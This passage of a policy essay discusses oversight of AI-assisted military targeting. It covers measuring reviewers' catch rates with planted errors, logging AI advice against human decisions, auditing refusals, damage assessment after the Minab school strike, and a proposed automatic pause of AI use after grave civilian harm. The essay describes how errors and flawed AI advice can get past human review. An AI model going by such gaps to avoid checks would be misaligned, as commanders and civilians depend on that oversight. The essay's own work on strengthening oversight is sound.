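Small tests are as imprecise here as they are before a war. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. If they catch 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. A headquarters that reviews 300 nominations a day and plants one error for every 50 nominations would need about five weeks to plant 200.

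The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If reviewers found 12 real errors in a week and catch 40% of all errors, there were probably about 30, and reviewers missed 18. If the 40% is based on only 20 planted errors, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 51. Even from that wide range, a commander could tell that review is letting some errors through. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so the control team should copy mistakes from earlier operations, such as identifying a building as a barracks when it now houses a clinic.

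### Logs, refusals and damage assessment

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A military log could record the same three things, plus the software version, the threshold, the date of each piece of evidence, the options on the screen and the reason for dismissing any warning. Headquarters could then compare how often the advice corrected reviewers with how often it misled them. In Yan's experiment, people who made a judgment before seeing the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10% of cases with misleading advice, and a wrong answer to a right one in 20% of cases with good advice.

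A log would also show whether staff had used AI to choose a particular target, which the US military couldn't determine after it killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Marijan wants these records to be detailed enough for independent review. Otherwise the command that made the mistake may be the only one able to read them, as has happened with the findings on Minab. But officers who expect outsiders to read their reasons may write less candidly.

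Auditors should review refusals as well as approvals, because refused nominations often get no follow-up, while a strike usually produces some evidence about its target. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 nominations and a separate team re-examines 30 of them. If 12 turn out to be valid targets, perhaps 40% of all the refusals were mistakes. The reviewers may distrust the software too much, or the screen may show them too little evidence to approve a valid target.

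Battle damage assessment has to cover whether the target was military as well as whether the weapon hit it. The strike on the school in Minab would count as a success if analysts looked only at accuracy. People who didn't choose the target should make this assessment, using local reports and hospital information as well as images. They should give the commander a first answer within a day or two of any credible report of civilian deaths. Until then, the software shouldn't use the strike's supposed success to propose further targets.

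Once investigators know why an error happened, staff should look for the same fault elsewhere. After the Minab strike, that would have meant searching for other cases where analysts' notes contradicted target records. Software could probably do this search within hours, and the results should go to other commands and to allies that use the same data. Staff can do all of this before an inquiry decides whom to punish.

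### An automatic pause after grave civilian harm

In a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes that Congress create a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend use of the AI system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and require a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team with an "error budget" stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a less automatic response, in which armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

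Commanders can object, with good reason, that an enemy could try to trigger a pause by faking evidence or by keeping civilians beside its launchers. During a pause, staff working without the software might find launchers too late to protect their own troops. The pause might not protect civilians either, because staff working by hand would still use the same outdated database. For example, switching off Maven would not have corrected the record behind the Minab strike.

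A narrower rule would answer most of this. Only the force's own damage assessment or an independent investigation would trigger the pause, not an enemy's claim alone. The pause would cover strikes that share the suspected fault, such as strikes on buildings with old records, whether or not staff had used AI to select the targets. Missile defence and attacks on moving launchers would continue. Each building could return to the target list once someone had checked its current use, so the pause would end sooner if the commander assigned more reviewers. Some buildings would escape attack for a few days, and the enemy might use the time to empty them.

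The press reported the military's preliminary finding about Minab on 11 March, when US forces had struck just over 5,500 targets. US forces struck roughly 7,500 more before the April ceasefire. If a pause had begun on 11 March, ten teams working around the clock and spending ten minutes on each building could have checked 1,440 buildings a day while attacks on launchers continued.
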